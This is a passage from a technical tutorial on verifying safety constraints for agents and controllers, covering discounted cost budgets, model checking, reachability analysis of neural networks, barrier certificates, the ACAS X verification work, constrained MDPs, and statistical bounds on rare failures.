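1. Let the agent lose a file whenever its balance is at least 1. The balance then stays between 0 and 100 for ever.
2. The first balance after the start is 200/99, whose denominator is divisible by 11. Subtracting a whole number leaves the denominator unchanged, and 100 has no factor of 11 to cancel, so every further step adds another factor of 11. No balance ever occurs twice.
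3. The automaton cannot treat two different balances between 0 and 100 as the same state. With γ = 0.99, costs of 0 and 1 can add up to any total from 0 to 100. Some continuation therefore costs more than the smaller balance and no more than the larger one, so the automaton has to reject it in one case and accept it in the other.

The automaton would thus need infinitely many states. But a budget of 0 forbids all costs, and a budget of 100 or more forbids nothing, so both have tiny automata.

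Where the exact automaton exists, it can save a lot of computation. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi, 2021) considers an agent that must keep its discounted cost under a threshold whatever its opponent does. If 1/γ is a whole number, this problem can be turned into a game about avoiding or reaching certain states, which can be solved in time proportional to the number of states and transitions. The standard method computes the best achievable cost by repeated updates, and the number of passes it needs over the whole game may grow with the number of states. The automaton also combines easily with rules in temporal logic.

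A whole-number 1/γ limits the discount factor γ to at most 0.5, so a cost ten steps away counts for at most a thousandth of the same cost now. *Synthesis from Satisficing and Temporal Goals* (Bansal, Kavraki and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that collects groceries while keeping its distance from a person in the shop. With such a discount factor, the robot takes the immediate reward and lets the person trap it.

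They therefore use finite automata that approximate the discounted sum, for discount factors where 1/γ = 1 + 2⁻ᵏ. The idea is to round the running value after each step. Applied to the balance η, one would round down to the nearest multiple of some small g. Each rounding loses less than g, and the discounted losses add up to less than

e = g γ / (1 − γ)

The automaton then never accepts a run that exceeds the budget, but it may reject a run that comes within e of the budget. If no step costs more than 1, the balance needs about γ / ((1 − γ)² e) values. For e = 0.1, it needs 900 values with γ = 0.9, about 99,000 with γ = 0.99 and about 10 million with γ = 0.999. The bound that Bansal, Kavraki and colleagues prove on the number of states in their own construction grows in the same way. It doubles when the error is halved and quadruples when 1/γ − 1 is halved.

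The state machine's size matters for verification because the product multiplies it by the number of environment states. It matters much less for a program that only watches a run, which can store η as a single number. Computers round that number, but always rounding it down ensures that the error never makes the check too lenient.

### Safety without a finite automaton

A budget of 3 at γ = 0.99 is still a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because every run that exceeds it does so at some finite step, and no continuation can bring the total back down. However, no finite memory is enough to recognise all the bad prefixes.

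*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) extends safety from rules to quantities. A quantity is safe if every false claim that its value is at least v can be refuted after a finite part of the run. It is co-safe if the same holds for every false claim that its value is at most v. The discounted sum is both, because an observer can narrow down its final value as closely as desired by waiting. If no step adds more than 1 before discounting, the rest of the run after n steps can add at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) to the total.

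When the values are ordinary numbers, these definitions can be stated in terms of the older one. A quantity is co-safe exactly when "at most v" is a safety property for every v, and safe exactly when "at least v" is a safety property for every v. So every discounted budget is a safety property, whatever the discount factor.

The result for "at least" is more surprising, since requirements to achieve something, such as "make a backup eventually", are often liveness properties. Discounting can give such a requirement a deadline. If the first backup earns 1, discounted at γ = 0.99, and a run must earn at least 0.5, the agent has to make the backup by step 68.

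With γ = 0.5, however, the strict limit "cost below 2" is not a safety property. A run with cost 1 at every step has a discounted total of exactly 2, so it breaks the limit, but after any finite number of steps the total could still end up below 2.

Long-run averages are at the other extreme. Boker and colleagues show that no finite observation can refute a claim that a system's average response time is at least v or at most v. For the same reason, an automaton could not enforce a limit on the long-run frequency of losses. A discounted budget avoids the problem only by giving later losses less and less weight.

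### Why a limit on the mean is not a rule about runs

So far, every run has had to stay within the budget. A constrained MDP usually limits only the expected cost, and in general no rule about single runs can express that limit.

Suppose the file agent chooses a method at the start of each run. The careful method loses no drafts, and the hasty one loses exactly two. The owner allows an average of one lost draft per run. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its method meets this limit exactly.

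No rule about single runs accepts the same policies as the owner's limit. Such a rule would have to accept the coin-tossing agent, half of whose runs lose two drafts. A policy meets a rule about single runs only if all its runs do, so the rule would have to accept runs that lose two drafts. It would then also accept an agent that always uses the hasty method, which the owner's limit rejects because that agent loses two drafts per run on average.

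The proof does not depend on the number of automaton states, so more memory would not help, and neither would using a liveness property. Requiring the rule to hold almost surely instead of surely makes no difference, since each method has probability one half. The proof needs a policy whose cost exceeds the budget in some runs but is low enough in others to keep the mean within it. No such policy exists with a budget of 0, because costs are never negative. If neither the environment nor the policy involves chance, the mean from a given starting state is the cost of the only possible run, and the running balance works again.

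Letting the agent break the rule with probability at most δ makes the translation work in this example, because the owner's limit is equivalent to a probability of at most 0.5 of losing two drafts. The translation fails once runs can lose different nonzero numbers of drafts. Suppose we add a reckless method that loses four drafts. The rule must reject runs that lose two drafts and runs that lose four, since an agent that always produces either kind exceeds the limit. To accept the coin-tossing agent, δ must be at least 0.5. But then the rule also accepts an agent that is reckless in half of its runs and careful in the rest, even though this agent loses two drafts on average and so exceeds the limit.

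Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a requirement on a whole set of runs. A limit on a mean is of this type, since whether one run is acceptable depends on the others. The requirement also has to refer to the probabilities of the runs. An agent that is hasty in 90 per cent of its runs has the same possible runs as one that is hasty in 50 per cent, but only the second meets the limit.

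### Limits that depend on the policy

Wachi and colleagues appear to offer a way round this. They claim that one can transform a limit on expected cumulative cost into a separate limit for each step. With the balance ηₜ defined as before, a policy π stays within the cumulative limit exactly when

E_π( cₜ ) ≤ E_π( ηₜ ) at every step t

where E_π is the average over the runs of π. The equivalence is correct, but the limit on the right depends on the policy. Their definition of the step-by-step formulation has limits that the designer fixes in advance, and fixed limits cannot do the job. Consider runs of two steps with a budget of 1 and no discounting:

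| Policy | Cost of first step | Cost of second step | Total | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Late | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |

The limit for the first step must be at least 1 to allow the early policy, and the limit for the second step must be at least 1 to allow the late policy. These limits then also allow the third policy, which uses twice the budget.

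Letting the limits depend on the policy avoids this, but the constraint still applies to the policy as a whole. To find the limit for step t, one has to know how much of the budget the policy uses on average before step t, including in runs that did not happen. In the almost-sure version, the balance depends only on the run so far, so one can add it to the state and check it as the run unfolds.

### Rules that guarantee a mean

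A designer who needs a rule about individual runs can still choose one strict enough to guarantee the bound on the mean. The simplest such rule requires every run to stay within ξ, which keeps the average within ξ too. However, this can exclude many acceptable policies. The file agent's quick mode meets a budget of 0.1 on average, but about 21 per cent of its runs have their first violation within 230 steps, which is early enough to make them exceed 0.1.

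A less restrictive option is to draw the budget for each run at random. Suppose a shield gives the agent a budget of two lost drafts in half of the runs and none in the other half, and enforces the budget it draws. The agent then loses at most one draft per run on average, whatever it does within its budget. An agent that is hasty only when it has a budget of two performs exactly like the coin-tossing agent. Sootla and colleagues' training with random budgets suggests that one policy can learn to work with many budgets.

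Any fixed lottery still excludes some policies that meet the limit. This one never allows a run that loses four drafts, so it excludes a policy that loses four in a quarter of its runs and none in the rest, even though that policy also averages one per run. The shield must also draw the budget itself, because an agent that could choose its own budget would have no reason to choose zero.

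## How is a state-machine criterion verified before deployment?

Verifying a rule about runs requires accounting for every run the agent could produce, including those nobody has simulated. Model checking does this by listing every state of a finite model. Reachability analysis follows sets of states at once, which suits agents controlled by neural networks. A barrier certificate reduces the problem to an inequality about a single step, and theorem proving derives safety from the equations of motion.

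### Searching a finite model

A model checker is a program that takes a finite model of the environment, a policy and a safety automaton. It builds their product by starting from the initial pair of states and adding every pair that a possible transition leads to. If it finds a pair containing "violated", it outputs the path that led there. If it runs out of new pairs first, no run of the model breaks the rule.

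Take the file agent with the clean-up job that nobody can cancel. Suppose that in "unsaved" its policy makes a backup with probability 0.9 and starts the job with probability 0.1, and that it keeps trying to make a backup while the job runs. The model checker would output the path

saved → unsaved → two steps left → one step left → violated

A developer can replay this path to find out where the policy went wrong.

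Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm also use the transition probabilities to solve the equations given earlier for the reach probability. If each backup attempt during the job succeeds with probability 0.9, starting the job leads to a violation with probability 0.01. Each edit therefore leads to a violation with probability 0.001, and 100 edits lead to at least one with probability 0.095. If the designer has not yet chosen a policy, the model checker can compute the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could produce.

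Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues (2016), in *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM*, applied this method to a drone that searches an arena for objects and carries them to a deposit site. Each state records the drone's position, its current task, the mission time, the battery charge, the number of objects still to find and the place where it interrupted its search. With three objects and a limit of 900 seconds, the model had 116,191,709 states. PRISM took about 8 minutes to build it and 5 to 14 minutes to check each property. Simulating 10,000 runs of the same mission took over two weeks.

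The probability of an emergency landing was between 0.0552 and 0.0628. The result is a range because PRISM required whole-number durations, and the researchers allowed each manoeuvre's duration to be rounded either down or up. The drone would meet a limit of 0.07 but not one of 0.05. A limit of 0.06 falls within the range, so the result doesn't establish whether the drone would meet it.

Model checking most often fails because the product becomes too large. With two objects and 500 seconds, the drone's model had about 36 million states and took 77 seconds to build. Adding one object and 400 seconds multiplied the number of states by 3.3 and the building time by 6.3. An automaton with many states multiplies the total again.

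A model that fits in memory may still be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues took their durations and probabilities from small simulations of single manoeuvres, and had not proved that the PRISM model matched those simulations. The upper limit of 0.0628 applies only to the model, and the real drone's risk could be higher if its battery drains faster than the simulated one.

### Following sets of states

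A drone's speed and position vary continuously, so no program can list all their values. If a neural network chooses the actions, the designer also has no simple formula for the policy. Closed-loop reachability analysis handles both problems by working with sets. "Closed-loop" means that the analysis includes the network and the physical system it controls, each affecting the other. Its input is the network, the equations of motion, a set of starting states, a set of unsafe states and a time horizon. The analysis then proceeds as follows:

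1. Enclose the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Calculate limits on the network's output for all the states in the shape.
3. Use these limits and the equations of motion to enclose every state that the system can reach before the network acts again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the horizon, checking whether any shape touches the unsafe set.

If no shape touches the unsafe set, the system is safe up to the horizon. If one does, there may be a real violation, or the shape may be too large. Tools therefore also search for an actual run that breaks the rule. If they find neither a proof nor such a run, the result is "unknown".

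The computed set of possible states can grow quickly when the calculation ignores how quantities depend on each other. Suppose a controller corrects half of a drone's sideways error x at each step, so that the new error is x − u with u = 0.5x. An error between −1 and 1 metre then shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that stores only the ranges of x and u also includes impossible combinations such as x = 1 with u = −0.5, so it computes a range from −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the true error is less than a millimetre, but the computed range extends about 58 metres to each side.

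Modern tools avoid much of this growth by using shapes that preserve some of the dependence between quantities. They can also split the starting set into smaller pieces and analyse each one separately, though this takes more computation.

An annual competition compares such tools. In the 2026 edition, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe, four tools attempted 12 problems on the same hardware. Some of the results were as follows, with times in seconds for completed proofs and a dash where the report lists no result:

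| Requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Quadrotor reaches a height and stays there | 33 | 3,466 | – | unknown |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, standard training | 412 | 135 | – | not verified |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |

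The times are not fully comparable, because immrax assumes the network reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. All the networks were small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could complete a proof only when the range of each uncertain starting value was a hundredth as wide. In the docking problem, simulated runs looked safe, but CORA's computed set grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which depends on the distance to the other spacecraft and makes the requirement nonlinear.

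Frequent decisions also make verification harder, because errors can build up from one decision to the next. In another problem, a network balances a pole on a cart by acting every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 times. CORA completed its proof only after the researchers cut the starting ranges to 40 per cent of their original width.

Designers can make an agent easier to verify by changing how they train it. In the obstacle problem, both of the robot's networks have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but the designers trained one of them on whole sets of nearby states instead of single points. CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify this network and almost seven minutes to verify the other.

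### An inequality for every step

A barrier certificate extends the invariant, which Lamport used for his buffer, to continuous states. It is a function B that is at most 0 at every starting state and above 0 at every unsafe state, and no step can take the system from B ≤ 0 to B > 0. If such a function exists, no run can reach an unsafe state.

When the system is random, B can limit the probability of a violation instead. It must then satisfy three conditions, where c is a constant that is not negative:

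B(s) ≥ 0 for every state s

B(s) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state s

E( B(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ = s ) ≤ B(s) + c for every safe state s

The third condition says that B rises by at most c per step in expectation. It follows that

Pr( violation within T steps ) ≤ B(s₀) + cT

The proof takes three steps:

1. Freeze each run when it first reaches an unsafe state, and let Zₜ be the value of B at step t of the frozen run.
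2. The expected value of Zₜ rises by at most c per step before the freeze and not at all afterwards, so E(Z_T) ≤ B(s₀) + cT.
3. Z_T is at least 1 if a violation has happened and at least 0 otherwise, so E(Z_T) is at least the probability of a violation.

If c = 0, the values of B form a supermartingale, which means that the expected next value never exceeds the current value. The limit is then B(s₀) for any number of steps.

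For the file agent in quick mode, let B be 0 until the rule is broken and 1 afterward. Each step breaks the rule with probability 0.001, so c = 0.001. Over 100 steps, the probability of a violation is at most 0.1, and the true value is 0.095. Over 1,000 steps, the upper bound is 1, which is uninformative, while the true probability is 0.632.

A certificate that changes with time can remove the gap. After t of T steps, if the rule is still intact, let B = 1 − 0.999^(T − t), the exact probability of a violation in the remaining steps. The expected value of B never changes, so c = 0 and the limit equals the true probability, 0.095. However, writing down this certificate requires already knowing the violation probability.

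Certificates are most useful when there are too many states to solve for the exact probability. Return to the drone that halves its sideways error, and let a gust w, with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ of 5 centimetres, push it at each step:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5 xₜ + wₜ

The gusts are independent, the drone starts with no error, and an error of a metre or more is unsafe. Take B(x) = x². Then

E( B(xₜ₊₁) ) = 0.25 xₜ² + σ² ≤ B(xₜ) + 0.0025

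One line of algebra covers every possible position, and the violation probability over 100 steps is at most 0.25, which is a very weak limit. If the gusts follow a normal distribution, B(x) = x⁴ also satisfies the conditions, with c = 3.6σ⁴, or about 0.0000225, and the limit falls to about 0.002. The drone is the same in both calculations, so a weak limit may reflect a poor choice of B. The second certificate also requires knowing how common extreme gusts are.

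When the policy is a neural network, people usually can't find B by hand, so one approach is to train a second network to serve as B. A verifier divides the states into small cells and uses bounds on both networks' outputs to check the conditions in each cell. If the conditions fail in some states, those states become new training data and the process repeats. The proof depends only on the final check, so it holds even though the training process is unreliable. However, the number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables, and a failed search for B does not show that the policy is unsafe.

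For rules about the order of events, B can depend on both the environment state and the automaton state. B must then be at least 1 for every pair in which the automaton state is "violated", and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

A similar certificate works for some liveness properties. Suppose a function V is never negative and falls by at least ε per step in expectation until the agent makes a backup. The expected number of steps until the backup is then at most V(s₀)/ε. For example, if each step is a backup attempt that succeeds with probability 0.9, V can be 1 before the backup and 0 afterwards. V then falls by 0.9 per step in expectation, so the expected number of attempts is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

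### Proving safety from the equations of motion

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with separate decisions, as when an aircraft climbs smoothly between instructions to its pilot. To prove such a system safe, a person writes it as a short program that contains both the possible decisions and the differential equations for the motion. The claim to prove has the form

p → [α] q

which means that if condition p holds at the start, condition q holds after every run of program α. The program can repeat any number of times, so the proof has no time limit.

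The person then supplies an invariant, and a theorem prover such as KeYmaera X checks each step until only statements about real numbers remain. Quantities such as speeds and reaction times can stay as symbols, so a single computer-checked proof covers all their values. The attempt may fail because no one finds a suitable invariant or because the remaining arithmetic is too hard. The person may also have to simplify the system so much that the proof no longer applies to the real one.

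### The ACAS X tables

The US Federal Aviation Administration started developing an onboard collision avoidance system after a series of mid-air collisions in the 1970s. Its planned successor, ACAS X, chooses its advice differently. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes how the system's designers modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process. They gave a near mid-air collision a large negative value and gave issuing an advisory a small negative value, because advisories disturb the pilot. They then computed the expected total value of each possible advisory in each situation and stored the results in a table. During flight, ACAS X looks up the situation and usually issues the advisory with the highest value.

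The policy came from a value function that weighs collisions against interruptions. Jeannin and colleagues checked it against the state-machine criterion that the other aircraft, called the intruder, must never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. No system can always meet this criterion, because two aircraft may already be too close to avoid each other, so they worked out when following a given advisory is safe.

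Consider the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and suppose for now that the pilot reacts immediately. The model assumes that she accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until she reaches the required speed. If her initial vertical speed is v, the target is v_lo and the minimum acceleration is a, then her height gain after t seconds is at least

H(t) = vt + (a/2) t² while t < (v_lo − v)/a

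H(t) = v_lo t − (v_lo − v)²/(2a) afterwards

The advisory is safe if the intruder is more than 100 feet below H(t) whenever the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally.

For example, suppose the two aircraft are flying level and head-on, 8,000 feet apart and closing at 800 feet per second. They come within 500 feet horizontally after about 9.4 seconds. By then the pilot has climbed at least 195 feet, so the advisory is safe if the intruder started less than about 95 feet above her. If she flies level for five seconds before reacting, she gains only about 70 feet. The advisory is then provably safe only if the intruder starts at least 30 feet below her, so it isn't provably safe for two aircraft at the same altitude.

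Jeannin and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that no near collision can occur if the intruder is in the safe region of each advisory when ACAS X issues it. They wrote each region in two equivalent forms. The first refers to every future moment, as in the condition above, and was easier to use in the proof. The second is a list of inequalities about the current situation, which a computer can check quickly. Most of the work went into simplifying the arithmetic, which involved 18 variables.

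In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) compared the safe regions with the advice at all 648,591,384,375 points in the table. They counted a point as a counterexample if it lay outside the safe region for the table's advisory but inside the safe region for another advisory. With a pilot delay of three seconds, 2.3 per cent of the points, or about 15 billion, were counterexamples. The other 97.7 per cent included points where no advisory met the conditions, so not all of them were safe.

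In one counterexample, the aircraft is climbing and the intruder is 1,200 feet above it, descending. If both continued, they would cross altitudes well before they met horizontally. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off and receives no further advice, the aircraft come within 67 feet vertically about 20 seconds later. The researchers traced this mainly to an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the designers began improving that part of the system. The 2016 paper describes a similar case that the ACAS X team had also found by simulation.

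Many counterexamples were less serious, because ACAS X is designed to wait before it interrupts a pilot and can correct its advice later. The 2016 analysis therefore added a weaker condition, which accepts an advisory if a later one can still prevent a near collision. This condition is close to the idea of the controllable safe set, since it is meant to identify points of no return. Between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, at most 0.14 per cent of the table, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

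In one of these, both aircraft are descending, and the intruder is 300 feet above and descending faster. The table's advice is to maintain the descent. Even the fastest descent it can later advise is too slow to escape the intruder, but an initial instruction to climb would have avoided it.

Jeannin and colleagues call this comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. ACAS X interpolates the scores between the stored points, so an advisory can have the highest score in the middle of a cell without having it at any corner. The analysis also leaves out later adjustments to the scores, such as those for nearby ground. Some of the remaining counterexamples may be harmless, because the proved conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary.

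The 2015 paper suggests three ways to build the safe regions into ACAS X: penalise advisories outside them when computing the table, replace those advisories during flight, or adjust their scores during flight. The first option doesn't settle how large the penalty should be, a problem designers face whenever they turn a rule into a reward.

Researchers have since extended the proofs. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) uses hybrid games, in which different players control different decisions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the two forms of the safe region to show how a proof about one version of a model can carry over to another.

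### From tables to neural networks

ACAS X also has a version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, which can advise turns. Its table was so large that researchers proposed replacing it with 45 small neural networks, which take up about a thousandth of the space. These networks became a standard test for verification tools.

Most of that work checks the networks without the aircraft. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists ten properties of this kind, which make 186 test problems. The first attempts to verify them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem. One property requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. But a network can satisfy this property and still cause a collision, because the direction of the turn and the later commands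 matter too.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the networks and the aircraft together. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which make the system's task easier.

Bak and Tran's method rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. The network then behaves like a finite table, so the method can check it by running it on each grid point, whatever its internal structure. Starting from the near collisions, the method works backwards one second at a time and keeps only the earlier states in which the network would have given the command needed to reach the later ones. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are still outside the system's range of about 60,000 feet, it has found a complete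 path to a near collision. Bak and Tran then replay the path through the original network without rounding. If the original avoids the near collision, they make the grid finer and try again.

The search usually found a near collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one case, the intruder approaches from behind, and the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turns it back into danger. Many of the other cases involve a slow aircraft and a fast intruder.

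Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes after restricting the system's own aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. This proof does not cover the original networks. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a near collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

Random simulation would probably have missed that case. In encounters where the aircraft also approached each other vertically, 1.5 million simulations produced an average of 0.07 near collisions. Even in 150 million simulations, the aircraft using the system never flew faster than 343 feet per second in a near collision. But the backward search does not measure how often near collisions happen in real traffic, so a system with these faults could still prevent many more collisions than it causes.

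Another approach uses the earlier proofs to check neural networks. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies it to networks for vertical collision avoidance. The theorem prover establishes which actions are safe in each state, and a second tool checks that the network always chooses one of them. The proof already covers the aircraft's motion, so the second tool doesn't have to follow it, and the guarantee has no time limit.

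Researchers also still use the networks as test cases for other questions. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds the probability that an ACAS Xu network gives an unsafe output when its input is random. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses open-source networks inspired by early versions of ACAS X to study how to certify neural networks for aircraft.

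### What a proof covers

A proof applies to the real agent only as far as the model matches that agent. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved that a network would bring a pendulum into the required range, using a model in which the network acts every 0.05 seconds. The tool immrax used a model in which the same network reacts continuously, and found a run that fails. Both results are correct for their models, so anyone who installs the network has to know which timing the hardware uses.

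Assumptions about people matter just as much. In one problem from the competition, an aircraft descends towards an intruder at 22.5 feet per second. CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved that the aircraft meets the requirement if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but both found a violation if she always chooses the worst one.

The labels determine what counts as a violation. In that problem, any vertical separation of 100 feet or less is labeled unsafe, even though the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds away from meeting horizontally, so a violation is not yet a near collision. Bak and Tran's labels can instead miss near collisions, because their analysis checks for them only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks.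 Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

The horizon limits how long the guarantee lasts. The proof about the car's safe distance covers only the first five seconds after the car in front starts to brake. One way to extend such a proof indefinitely is to show that all the states reachable at some later time lie inside the original starting set, so the same argument applies again from that point. With a barrier certificate, the guarantee weakens as T grows unless c is 0. The ACAS X safety theorem has no time limit, but it requires every advisory to satisfy the safe-region condition when it is issued, and the table's advisories did not always do so.

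## How is a value-function bound verified?

A policy meets a value-function bound if a single number, usually its expected cost, is within a set budget. An assessor can calculate this number from an exact model, but can only estimate it from an approximate model or a record of runs. In that case, the policy passes only if the estimate plus its margin of error is within the budget.

### Solving for the expected cost

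With an exact model, the one-step equation gives one linear equation per state. Suppose that in "saved", the file agent edits with probability 0.5 and otherwise waits. In "unsaved", it makes a backup with probability 0.998 and deletes the file with probability 0.002. The first violation costs 1 and nothing after it costs anything. With γ = 0.99, the expected costs from the two states satisfy

V_saved = 0.99 × (0.5 V_saved + 0.5 V_unsaved)

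V_unsaved = 0.002 + 0.99 × 0.998 × V_saved

The solution is about 0.062 from "saved" and 0.063 from "unsaved", so the agent meets a budget of 0.1 from either state. In general, if the vector c lists the expected cost of one step from each state and the matrix P^π holds the transition probabilities under the policy, then

V = c + γ P^π V, so V = (I − γ P^π)⁻¹ c

For models too large to solve directly, a computer can start with V = 0 and apply the equation repeatedly. If no step costs more than 1, the result after k passes is too low by at most γᵏ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, it takes 1,146 passes to bring this error below 0.001.

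One can also check a proposed upper bound W without solving for V. If W ≥ c + γ P^π W in every state, then W ≥ V in every state. Let d be the smallest value of W − V. Subtracting the equation for V from the inequality gives d ≥ γd, so d cannot be negative. As with a barrier certificate, a one-step inequality implies a bound on the whole run.

### Searching over all policies

To find out whether any policy meets the budget, one can make the agent's behaviour the unknown. Let ρ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. If rewards and costs have the same discount factor, the constrained MDP becomes a linear program:

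maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a), subject to

Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ ξ

Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a) for every state s′

ρ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a

The second constraint requires every visit to s′ to be either the start of a run or the result of a transition. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the program in this form and recovers the policy by dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for state s. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) uses a fixed-horizon version with a separate ρ for each time step.

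If no ρ satisfies the constraints, no policy meets the budget. This includes policies with memory. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) notes that it is enough to consider policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. For the file agent choosing between careful and quick mode with a budget of 0.05, the program directly gives the mixture with 55 per cent quick mode. Its dual gives the Lagrange multiplier of 901 that the Lagrangian method had to search for.

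### When the model is slightly wrong

Suppose the model has the right costs but puts up to a share ε of the probability on the wrong next states at each step. The simulation lemma limits the resulting error in the value. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the original version states that

| V − V̂ | ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

where V̂ is the value in the model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replace this with the best possible limit:

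| V − V̂ | ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

With γ = 0.99, no value can exceed 100. For ε = 0.0001, both versions of the bound limit the error to about 1. For ε = 0.02, the original bound is 198, which is larger than any possible error, and the new bound is 66.

The original bound is too loose because its proof adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step, and the total can eventually exceed 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the true and modelled distributions over states, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same factor to estimate how a guarantee weakens.

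Discounting limits the effect of the model's errors because its predictions are worst for late steps, which count least. Lobel and Parr show that their limit is exact with an example much like the file agent's two modes. In one environment, the agent stays in a good state forever, while in the other it leaves that state with probability ε at each step and never returns. This chance of leaving has the same effect on the value as a lower discount factor. Without discounting, even a tiny ε can eventually make the two environments completely different.

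For the file agent, only the first violation adds to the cost, so the error is at most ε/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), or about 0.01 when ε = 0.0001. If the calculated cost is 0.062, the real cost is therefore at most 0.072, which is within the budget of 0.1.

### Estimating the cost from runs

An assessor without a model can run the agent many times and average the costs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average is far from the true expected cost. For n independent runs that each cost between 0 and 1,

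Pr( | average − V_c | ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and t to 0.01 gives n = ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 runs. This number doesn't depend on how many states the environment has or how complicated the policy is. If the assessor only needs an upper limit on the cost, about 15,000 runs are enough.

However, the number of runs grows with the square of the range of possible costs. If losing the production database has a cost of 1,000, the same accuracy of 0.01 requires about 18 billion runs. The range must include the worst possible run, even if nobody has observed it. For example, a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing the database adds 0.02 to the expected cost, but there is a 69 per cent chance that 18,400 runs will include no such loss.

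*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) tests the expected safety cost of a language model with Student's t-test, and gives Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. The t-test uses the observed spread of the costs, so it often needs fewer samples, but it is exact only if the average is normally distributed. The t-test is a poor choice for rare violations because if no sample contains one, the observed spread is zero and so is the test's upper limit on the cost, however small the sample.

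### Violations too rare to observe

There is a better way to use a record without failures. If each run fails with probability p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

To claim a failure rate below one in a million, an assessor needs about three million runs without a failure. At one minute per run, this would take a single machine almost six years. If one run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate after n runs rises to about 4.7/n, and the claim requires about 4.7 million runs. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 trillion runs even with no failures, because it does not account for the low variance of rare failures.

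The same formula gives the number of steps needed to tell the file agent's two modes apart. Quick mode has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 steps without a violation, so a clean record of that length is good evidence that the agent is not in quick mode. The same record is hardly any evidence against a mode that breaks the rule once in a million steps, although that mode is also certain to break it eventually.

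These limits apply only to the policy that produced the runs, under the test conditions. If the developer retrains the agent or users give it different tasks, the count has to start again.

### Using runs from another policy

Testing a new policy may be too dangerous if nobody yet knows its cost. Off-policy evaluation estimates the cost from runs of an older policy, b. One method, importance sampling, multiplies the cost of each old run by a weight:

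w = π(a₀ | s₀)/b(a₀ | s₀) · … · π(aₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁)/b(aₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁)

Each run's weight is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The environment's transition probabilities cancel, so the assessor doesn't need to know them. The weighted average is correct in expectation as long as the old policy has some chance of taking any action the new one might take.

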